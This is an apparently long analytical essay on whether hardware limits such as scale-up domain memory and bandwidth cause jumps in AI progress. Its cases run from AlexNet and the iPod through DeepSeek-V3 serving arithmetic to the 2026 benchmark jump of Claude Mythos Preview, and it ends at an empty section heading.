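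The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. By this measure, a smaller version of AlexNet trained on one graphics card had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the network trained on two. AlexNet beat the runner-up by about ten points, so the extra memory can explain only a small part of its lead. The speed of graphics cards, the large set of labelled images and better training methods probably mattered more. The extra memory helped by allowing a larger network to be trained, so its contribution was a form of scaling.

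AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that AlexNet, whose win looked sudden at the time, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates. A rough calculation suggests it was about three years ahead. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012 without extra training images. At 2.4 points a year, its 9.4-point gain would have taken nearly four years instead of one. The estimate is weak because two earlier competitions hardly establish a trend.

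The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate in cases like this. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, notes that faster processors let researchers train larger networks on more data. They also let researchers run more experiments, which leads to better algorithms. He cites an earlier study by Grace, which found that in several fields better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to performance as better hardware.

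### The iPod

Portable music players show that passing a technical threshold does not guarantee commercial success. Apple's first iPod, released in late 2001, had a 5 GB hard disk that could hold about 1,000 songs. Creative's Nomad Jukebox had offered 6 GB a year earlier, but it used a larger disk and was about the size of a portable CD player. The iPod's disk was 1.8 inches across, so the player fitted in a pocket.

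If there was an entry threshold, it was probably fitting a large music collection in a pocket-sized device. The iPod did this in 2001, but its sales took off later.

| Apple's financial year (to September) | iPods sold |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | About 380,000 |
| 2003 | 940,000 |
| 2004 | 4.4 million |
| 2005 | 22.5 million |

iPod sales rose about fivefold in each of the last two years, fast enough to call a deployment jump. By then Apple had made the iPod work with Windows, opened an online music shop and introduced smaller and cheaper models. One of the 2005 models, the iPod shuffle, had no disk and stored far fewer songs on flash memory. The small disk made the original iPod possible, but someone who predicted the boom only from when such disks would arrive would have been about three years early.

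### Bandwidth and chess

Some measures showed no large jump despite major changes in technology. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, although the industry switched from copper to optical fibre in that period. It also found none in bandwidth multiplied by distance for all telecommunications between 1840 and 2015.

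That second period includes the first transatlantic telegraph, which AI Impacts puts 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the time needed to send a short message across the ocean. The two results are compatible because the bandwidth record compares the telegraph with other telecommunications instead of ships, and by that standard it was slow. Bandwidth also grew so fast that a new cable could multiply a route's capacity several times without counting as a discontinuity.

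Computer chess also improved steadily. AI Impacts used the rating of the best program on a Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. Computers gained a great deal of memory over that period, which chess programs, like checkers programs, can use for endgame databases. Lake and colleagues explain that these databases had little effect on tournament chess, at least up to the early 1990s. Chess has more kinds of piece than checkers, so it has many different endgames, each of them rare, and most games are effectively over before the endgame begins. Checkers has only two kinds of piece, and players must capture when they can, so the forward search runs deeper and often reaches the database while many pieces are still on the board.

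A chess rating depends on results across many games, so an improvement must help in a large share of those games to raise the rating much. A database that plays one rare endgame perfectly may turn some losses into draws but barely change the rating. Total bandwidth is similar, because each new cable adds to the capacity of the many already in service. AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so the smooth results for chess, bandwidth and image recognition are more informative than if it had picked trends at random.

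In these cases, only narrow measures changed suddenly, such as whether anyone had solved checkers, how much memory was worth buying after a switch to flash, or how many people bought one company's music player. A broad measure could still jump if the same shortage held back most of what it covers. None of these cases involved such a widespread shortage, and where memory was short, programmers usually found slower methods that used less of it.

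## Does the memory in one machine limit which AI models can be used?

When the checkers team ran short of memory, it kept part of its data on disk and waited longer. A company that serves an AI model to the public can't wait as long, because customers want answers within seconds or minutes. It can add chips instead, but this works well only if the chips can exchange data quickly. The relevant "machine" is therefore the scale-up domain, the group of accelerators connected by very fast links. For NVIDIA's customers, this was a server with eight chips until racks with 72 began to replace it in 2025.

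### Sharing the weights among users

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who used to work on AI chips at Google and now runs the chip startup MatX, explains the arithmetic of a single decode step. The step produces one token for every user on the system. The chips have to read the weights and each user's KV cache from memory, and they have to do a calculation with the active parameters for each user:

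reading time = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

calculation time = users × active parameters ÷ calculation speed

The step takes at least as long as the larger of the two.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example because its design is public. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. Most of the parameters are in blocks called experts. Nearly every layer has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them plus one that all tokens share. For a single user, the chips read only the experts that user's token needs. But 200 users' tokens need different experts, so the chips use almost all 256 at every step and have to read nearly the whole model.

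At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 336 GB. An NVIDIA Blackwell accelerator reads 8 TB per second, so eight of them together can read the model in about 5 milliseconds. This takes the same time for 2,000 users as for 200, so serving 2,000 cuts the reading time per user to a tenth. Pope says serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving them together.

Adding users stops lowering the cost per token once the calculation takes longer than reading the weights. Pope estimates that this happens at about 300 users times the ratio of total to active parameters. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek, which gives about 2,400 users, but the parameter counts in DeepSeek's report give a ratio of 18, or about 5,400 users. Each user needs a cache in the same memory as the weights, so a machine that can barely hold the model can serve only a few users at once. Its price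 per token is high because those few users share the cost of reading the weights.

Bandwidth limits speed because no user can get tokens faster than the chips can read the weights. But chips that work on the same layer can read different parts of it at the same time, so seventy-two Blackwell chips could read DeepSeek-V3's weights in about 0.6 milliseconds.

To divide a layer in this way, operators usually put different experts on different chips. Pope's example spreads 256 experts over 64 of the chips in a rack, four to a chip. In every layer, each token's intermediate results go to the chips with the right experts and then come back. If a layer is spread over two racks, about half of this traffic has to use the network between racks, which is 18 times slower than the network inside a rack, based on the figures in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. Pope's rule of thumb is eight times.

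### How many machines fit in a chain

Pipelining lets two racks run a model with far less traffic between them. The first rack runs the first half of the layers and sends its results to the second, which runs the rest. Each token then crosses the slow link once per rack instead of twice per layer.

Pope says that pipelining lets the weights fit into memory but doesn't increase speed. The second rack can't start on a token until the first has finished, so the racks read their memories one after the other. Pipelining also makes no extra room for KV caches. Each rack stores the cache for fewer layers, but keeping all the racks busy takes more users, and the two effects cancel.

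In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasting, used this reasoning to calculate a maximum model size. He sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes the software triples the speed by predicting several tokens ahead and checking them together. Each pass through the model can then take at most 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds.

Suppose that weights fill half of each machine's memory and caches fill the other half. Let T be the time a machine needs to read its whole memory, and N the number of machines in the chain. Reading the weights takes T/2 on each machine, or N × T/2 altogether. The caches add only T/2 however long the chain is, because N groups of users move through it at once and each machine reads only the caches of the group it is working on. This gives:

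time per pass = (N + 1) × T ÷ 2

For this to be no more than 37.5 milliseconds, N + 1 can be at most 75 ÷ T, with T in milliseconds. An H100 server, the standard eight-chip machine of 2023, takes about 20 milliseconds to read its memory. 75 ÷ 20 is 3.75, so N + 1 can be at most 3, and the chain can have at most two servers. A GB200 NVL72 rack takes 24 milliseconds, so a chain of these racks can also have at most two.

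A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte, and the weights can use half of the machine's memory, so the machine can hold at most one parameter per byte of memory.

| Machine | Memory | Time to read it | Longest chain | Largest model (parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 server, 8 chips | 640 GB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
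| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |

The cap rises about 21-fold from the H100 server to the GB200 rack, because the rack has nine times as many chips and each chip has 2.4 times as much memory. Bandwidth per chip grew almost as much as memory per chip, so the reading time hardly changed.

The H200 and the GB300 have more memory than the machines listed above them but lower caps, partly because the calculation assumes that weights fill exactly half of the memory. An operator could put fewer weights in each GB300 rack and chain two racks. With pipelining, the time to read the weights is their total size divided by the bandwidth of one machine, however many machines hold them. So the cap depends mainly on how much one scale-up domain can read in the time available, and only indirectly on how much it can store.

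The caps depend heavily on the speed target. At 40 tokens per second instead of 80, the same formula allows six H100 servers and 3.8 trillion parameters, or five GB200 racks and about 69 trillion parameters. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 4 would halve every cap. Nesov ignores calculation and networking time, and expects real systems that meet his target in his calculation to reach perhaps 60 tokens per second.

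### Did models outgrow their servers?

Nesov compares these caps with the model sizes that would have made the best use of the training compute available. Training takes about 6 calculations per active parameter per token. From published experiments, he estimates that a model with eight times as many total as active parameters learns most efficiently from about 120 tokens per active parameter. Training compute is then 720 times the square of the number of active parameters, and so:

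active parameters = √(training compute ÷ 720)

| Year of model | Training compute (operations) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |

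On these figures, the best model for 2024's training compute was more than three times too large for the servers of the time, but the best model for 2026's fits easily into the newer racks. Nesov concludes that the hardware for running models limited them most in 2024.

The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so Nesov estimates them. He calculates training compute from reports and rumours about the number of chips, assuming three months of training at 40% chip utilisation. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably had around 7 trillion parameters. It came out before there were enough racks to serve it. A chain of five eight-chip Blackwell servers could have run it, but at no more than 44 tokens per second. If GPT-4.5 was faster than that, he adds, it may have been smaller than he estimates.

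A bigger problem is that his "best" size accounts only for the cost of training. Developers also pay to run their models, and a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Pope argues that developers should spend about as much on training a model as on running it. He estimates that this leads them to train on perhaps 100 times as much text as would be best if they paid only for training. A developer in 2024 might therefore have chosen a model well below 4.2 trillion parameters even with unlimited memory.

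The history of model sizes fits both explanations. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that GPT-4 was rumoured to have over a trillion parameters in 2023 and that much larger models had appeared only recently. Google offers a partial test, because its chips have had large scale-up domains for years. When Patel suggested that this was why Google's Gemini models had seemed to be ahead, Pope was not sure how much of the lead it explained. Better model designs and training data were also possible reasons.

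### Reinforcement learning

The same speed limit affects reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, as it does for a customer, and an attempt at a hard problem can be very long. Nesov uses 50,000 tokens as a typical length.

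At 40 tokens per second, such an attempt takes about 21 minutes. If each update to the weights has to wait for a round of attempts, three months of training allows about 6,300 updates at that speed, but only about 1,600 at 10 tokens per second. Buying more machines lets the developer run more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes just as long. Nesov regards this as the one case where slow hardware can make a large model impractical altogether, because the model may get too few updates to learn much.

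Developers can soften the limit by starting new attempts before the last update is ready. The model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, which works less well if the versions are too far apart.

Reinforcement learning also needs fewer machines than serving the public does. Nesov notes that the first racks of a new type usually come online months to a year before most of the others. A developer can use these first racks to train a larger model long before it has enough racks to offer that model to all its customers. In this case, memory and bandwidth affect what the best models can do by making it practical to train a larger model.

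### Tests of racks against servers

The most useful comparison uses the same generation of chips in both machines. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) reports a 22 May 2026 test of the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell chips in a 72-chip rack and in eight-chip servers. At 125 tokens per second per user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as the servers, at a little over a quarter of the cost. SemiAnalysis recommends the rack for speeds between 75 and 200 tokens per second.

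The weights take up less than a quarter of the memory in one of those servers, so the rack's advantage did not come from making the model fit. SemiAnalysis attributes it to the rack's fast links, which let it spread the experts over as many as 32 chips, while those in a server connect only eight. This supports Pope's view that connecting more chips with fast links helps mainly by pooling their bandwidth. The test used short requests, with about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and longer ones would need more memory.

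MLPerf, a benchmark run by an industry consortium, provides results from 2025. NVIDIA reports these speeds for the same DeepSeek model, in tokens per second per chip:

| Machine | No time limit | With limits on response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1,253 | 556 |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 4,024 | 2,327 |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 5,842 | 2,907 |

The GB200 rack's lead over the server grows from 3.2 times to 4.2 times when users need quick responses, as one would expect if bandwidth and links matter most for speed. But the racks also had newer chips, and the consortium had not verified the server's results. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports NVIDIA's larger figure of up to 35 times lower cost per token than the generation before Blackwell, but that figure also combines the effects of better chips and larger domains.

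In one 2026 result, a single server ran a large model faster than a rack with ordinary software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program called TileRT, which ran the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 on one eight-chip Blackwell server at 340 tokens per second. The fastest result for a GB300 rack with ordinary software was 181 tokens per second. However, the server could handle only one request at a time, and it did less work per chip than a rack that gave twelve users 154 tokens per second each.

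Memory bandwidth is often not what limits real systems at very high speeds. If bandwidth were the only limit, the server could produce about 3,000 tokens per second for one user with the weights stored at 4 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, conventional software loses most of that speed in starting and coordinating thousands of small operations. An estimate like Nesov's counts only the time spent reading memory, so it gives a maximum speed, and actual systems may be much slower. Better software can sometimes increase speed more than a bigger machine can.

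### DeepSeek's 320 chips

The main objection to Nesov's cap is that DeepSeek ran a popular service with its model split across many servers. Each of its H800 servers had eight 80 GB chips, slightly too little memory to hold DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per parameter. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 40 servers, or 320 chips, instead of chaining a few servers together. Each chip held one expert per layer, and 64 of the chips held the shared expert and spare copies of the busiest experts.

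With this arrangement, each chip reads very few of the experts' weights. All 320 chips read their share at the same time, so DeepSeek got much of the benefit of a huge scale-up domain without having one.

Others have done the same on a smaller scale. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek set-up with 18 servers, whose 144 chips each produced an average of 1,850 tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,800 tokens per second per chip on 12 H100 servers running open-source software.

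Splitting the model across servers took a lot of engineering. During training, DeepSeek used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and it asked chip makers to merge the fast network within servers and the slower one between them.

Nesov accepts that the method works for DeepSeek-V3 but doubts that it will work for much larger models, partly because they have more data to send. For each expert it uses, DeepSeek-V3 sends out 7,168 numbers and gets 7,168 back. Each token uses nine experts in each of 58 layers, which adds up to about 11 MB if serving uses the same number formats as training. A link of 50 GB per second could carry that for about 4,500 tokens per second per chip. That is roughly 2.4 times what DeepSeek achieved, so the network had some spare capacity, but not a great deal.

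This reason looks weak for larger models. By Nesov's rule of thumb, those lists lengthen no faster than the square root of the number of active parameters. A model with 30 times as many active parameters would send about 5.5 times as much data per token but do 30 times as much calculation, so on the same chips, sending data would take a smaller share of the time. Faster chips would cancel part of this advantage. A GB200 chip calculates about 2.5 times as fast as DeepSeek's did, but its external network link is no faster.

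His other reason, delay, is stronger. DeepSeek's method needs two exchanges in each of 58 layers, or 116 per pass through the model. To meet Nesov's target of 37.5 milliseconds, each exchange would have to take less than a third of a millisecond, even if nothing else took any time. Pope guesses that a hop between racks takes a few milliseconds, though he says he could be wrong by a factor of ten. DeepSeek's hops must have been much faster than that, since at 2 milliseconds each the exchanges alone would have taken almost a quarter of a second. DeepSeek does other users' calculations during the exchanges, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't speed up any one user's answer. Larger models often have more layers, and so more exchanges. None of these deployments used a model with 5 or 10 trillion parameters, so it's unclear how slow one would be.

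### A wall or a rising cost?

Nesov suggests that a model twice as large might suddenly cost three times as much to serve once it outgrows the hardware, and that developers avoid this when they can. He does not claim that large models are impossible to run on small servers.

His formula suggests a gentler rise. Suppose an operator gives up on 80 tokens per second and chains together as many H100 servers as the model needs. If reading memory is the only thing that takes time, and users' caches are the same size for every model, then the cost per token is proportional to the time per pass.

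| Total parameters | H100 servers in the chain | Tokens per second for each user, at most | Cost per token (smallest model = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 trillion | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 4.2 trillion | 7 | 38 | 2.7 |
| 10 trillion | 16 | 18 | 5.7 |

Larger models cost more to run, but the cost rises without a sudden jump, so the memory in one machine doesn't set a hard limit on which models can be used. A model nearly eight times as large costs almost six times as much per token and runs at less than a fifth of the speed. Larger caches and delays between servers would make the real rise steeper, while spreading out the experts, as DeepSeek did, might make it less steep.

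This matters more when answers are long. Eighteen tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it would be fast enough for ordinary conversation. But a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies would take 19 minutes. One GB200 rack could run the same 10-trillion-parameter model at up to 125 tokens per second and finish in under three minutes. In reinforcement learning with attempts of 50,000 tokens, the chain of H100 servers would allow about 2,800 updates in three months, and the rack almost 20,000. Eight-chip servers therefore became a more serious limit as models began to reason at length.

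The change was abrupt mainly because the hardware comes in large units. NVIDIA's standard scale-up domain went from eight chips to 72 in one generation, and Pope says this was mostly a decision to design whole racks instead of trays, with no major technical obstacle. A developer with a 10-trillion-parameter model ready to run could get about seven times the speed from its first rack. The speedup would reach its customers more gradually, because serving them all takes many racks, and Nesov expects a company to need about a year after a new type of rack is released to get enough of them.

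## Did new hardware cause the jump seen in Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its abilities, especially at hacking. It gave a limited group of partners access to find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to Nesov, a few companies had only recently obtained enough large machines to serve models several times bigger than before, so the timing is consistent with hardware having caused the jump.

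### How far ahead was it?

Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, released only two months earlier. Most attempts to measure the leap use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with a different set of benchmarks. Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos Preview when Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so outsiders had to estimate one.

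Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, and Anthropic gives the ratio as 4.28. Multiplying the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by 4.28 gives the estimate of over eight months' progress at the earlier rate.

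That estimate is probably too high, because the steeper line depends on a single new model. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. At that rate, the model was about five months ahead of the trend, which amounts to seven months of progress in two months.

Other estimates range from less than one month to seven months. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) rebuilt the public index from published results and compared Mythos with models from all developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

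| Tests used | Compared with | Months ahead of trend | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index | Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 | |
| Public index, rebuilt | All developers | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Public index with some benchmarks changed | All developers | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's score converted to the public index | All developers | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Cyber benchmarks available in early May | All developers | 0.75 | Up to 2.6 |
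| Cyber benchmarks available in June | All developers | 7 | 3 to 13 |

The results for general ability differ mainly because Anthropic had been behind. On the public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 158.6. If Mythos Preview was at about 161, it was six points above Anthropic's previous best but only two and a half above OpenAI's. The best score across all developers had been rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of two and a half points would be expected to take about two months, and Mythos Preview came about one month after GPT-5.4 Pro.

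The cyber results also differ because evaluators tested two versions of the model, an early one and the stronger one that partners received in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later that month. The best models already scored close to the maximum on several of the first benchmarks, but newer and harder tests then showed a wide gap. The April version succeeded in three out of ten attempts on a simulated network that no other model had got through. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the cyber trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview.

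Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. It is less clear that the model was much better at finding weaknesses. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program. The rise in recorded flaws may therefore be partly a deployment jump.

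The evidence from time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, is also mixed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 17.4 hours for the early Mythos Preview, about the growth expected in two months if horizons double every three to four months. At an 80% success rate, it rose from 70 minutes to 3.1 hours, well ahead of that pace. The two models' error ranges overlap at both success rates.

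The jump was large for Anthropic and for exploit development, but small for AI in general. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for cyber capabilities, 13 months, is far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

### Evidence for a larger model

Anthropic hasn't published how many parameters Mythos Preview has. The best public clue is a set of internal measurements that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

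*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, gives a loss of 0.250 for both Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The report also describes the Fable line as having a larger pretrained base than the Opus line. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 share a base, Mythos Preview was larger than an Opus model.

The price of Claude Mythos Preview also suggests that it is a larger model. *How good is Mythos?* puts its price per token at four to five times that of GPT-5.5. Larger models cost more to run, but a company with few machines and high demand might also charge a high price for a smaller model.

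Opus 4.7 is stronger evidence. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview and put it only 1.0 points above the old trend. Anthropic presumably had much the same training methods available for both models. If better methods had been the main cause, Opus 4.7 should have improved too, unless the methods arrived too late or cost too much to use on it. A difference in size explains the gap more simply.

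*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that Ironwood, a Google chip that works in very large scale-up domains, lets Google and Anthropic serve larger models in 2026 than OpenAI can. Nesov infers this from announced hardware and typical construction times. This inference does not establish which machines ran Mythos Preview, or that older ones could not have run it.

The limited release also weakens the case that new hardware caused the jump. Anthropic was serving a small group of partners, so it did not need enough machines for millions of users, and slower servers might have been good enough. Hardware could still have mattered earlier, during reinforcement learning, because a model that writes slowly gets fewer updates in the same amount of time.

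Google's large scale-up domains were not enough to give its released models a lead. On Epoch AI's list, Google's best model through July 2026 scored 154.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 in April without Google's chips. This comparison is rough and does not rule out a hardware effect, because Google may have chosen not to release its largest models. But it does show that a company could roughly match Mythos Preview's general score without the hardware that Nesov considers decisive.

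### Training compute

Before Anthropic disclosed anything about compute, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos Preview had taken about 10^27 operations to train. That would roughly match the long-run growth of training compute, so the model could have been ahead of Anthropic's own trend because Anthropic had been training smaller models than it could afford.

In December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Mythos Preview could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and he uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Because of McCandlish's statement, he also cut his estimate for the Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to perhaps 450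 billion. Such estimates are too uncertain to show whether a model was too big for a given machine.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was confident that Anthropic's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that this conclusion may apply only to the faster rate of progress over the whole period, in which case one unusually large training run could still explain a single jump.

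### Better reinforcement learning

Anthropic says the gains it could identify came from human research, done without much help from AI, but it keeps the details secret. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate because it has produced bigger jumps before. The table takes its loss figures and scores on Anthropic's index from 机器之心. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

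| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

The step of about eight points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is well within what reinforcement learning can produce. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which Nesov thinks was very large, had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Fable 5.1 scored nearly five points more than Fable 5 with almost no change in loss.

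The loss figures suggest that pretraining had improved as well. Claude's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 with Mythos Preview fourteen months later. Because the gap is so long, the fall doesn't show how much of the improvement arrived with Mythos Preview. A larger model and better reinforcement learning could also increase each other's effects, since reinforcement learning builds on the pretrained model.

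### Catching up, or luck

Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later than OpenAI.

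The public scores partly support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. In August 2025 its best model, Opus 4.1, was 5.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. By February 2026 Opus 4.6 was 1.2 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic had gained 10.5 points in six months, a rate of 21 a year, before Mythos Preview appeared. Catching up accounts well for the steeper line that starts at Opus 4.5, but it explains less of the jump to Mythos Preview, because most of the gap had already closed.

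Chance could account for much of the lead on the public index. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for leading models extend about three points either way, equal to two or three months of progress. The choice of dates also affects the lead. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, which makes it look too early. Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June with a score of 162.5. A trend line starting from GPT-5 and rising 14 points a year would have reached 161.7 by then, so Fable 5 was less than a month ahead. Chance is a weaker explanation for the cyber results, where even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a three-month lead.

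### What later models did to the trend

Anthropic's scores kept rising faster than before, which a one-off change in hardware should not have caused by itself. Such a change should have raised the scores once, after which they would have risen at the old pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 with all developers included. METR guessed that AI's own help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

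A jump in scores and faster growth can occur together. dprkay finds that the scores fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, and that METR's analysis is evidence only against a jump with no change in growth rate.

Anthropic's Opus models soon closed much of the gap. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 on the public index in April and Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in May. Opus 5 reached 161.6 in July, within a point of Fable 5. If Opus models are smaller, as the evidence suggests, then greater size gave a lead of only a few months. But dprkay thinks Anthropic may have trained the later Opus models partly on the output of the Mythos models, so the larger model could have been necessary for making the smaller ones.

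### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in early 2026. In November, the company's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 of those models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

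Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave the token that came next. A fall of 0.156 therefore multiplies the typical value of p by e^0.156, or 1.17. This makes the right token 17% more probable each year, compared with about 2% at the old rate.

Part of this might be a measurement problem. OpenAI used a small amount of text from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports concerns about a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens and a possible measurement artefact. He doubts that an artefact explains the curve. The token change came with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to have caused a break in 2026.

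More training compute alone does not explain the jump. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than compute to Anthropic's progress in recent years. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027, but those would come too late to explain the break in February.

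gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. This would be an overhang, and gw thinks Cotra and Denain should have treated it as the explanation to beat. It fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

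He also notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 have similar losses. So OpenAI had a base model about as good as GPT-5.5's in February 2025, fourteen months before GPT-5.5 came out, yet GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the public index. Two explanations fit these losses. OpenAI may have had to wait for machines that could run a model of that size fast enough for reinforcement learning and for customers. Or it may have learned to get the same loss from a smaller model, in which case new machines mattered less.

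The break in loss also came without an equally large jump in ability. 机器之心 reports that METR saw no matching acceleration in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note published on 5 December, in which METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If it is right, a model with a much better loss may gain less than expected from long reasoning.

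### Hardware's role is undecided

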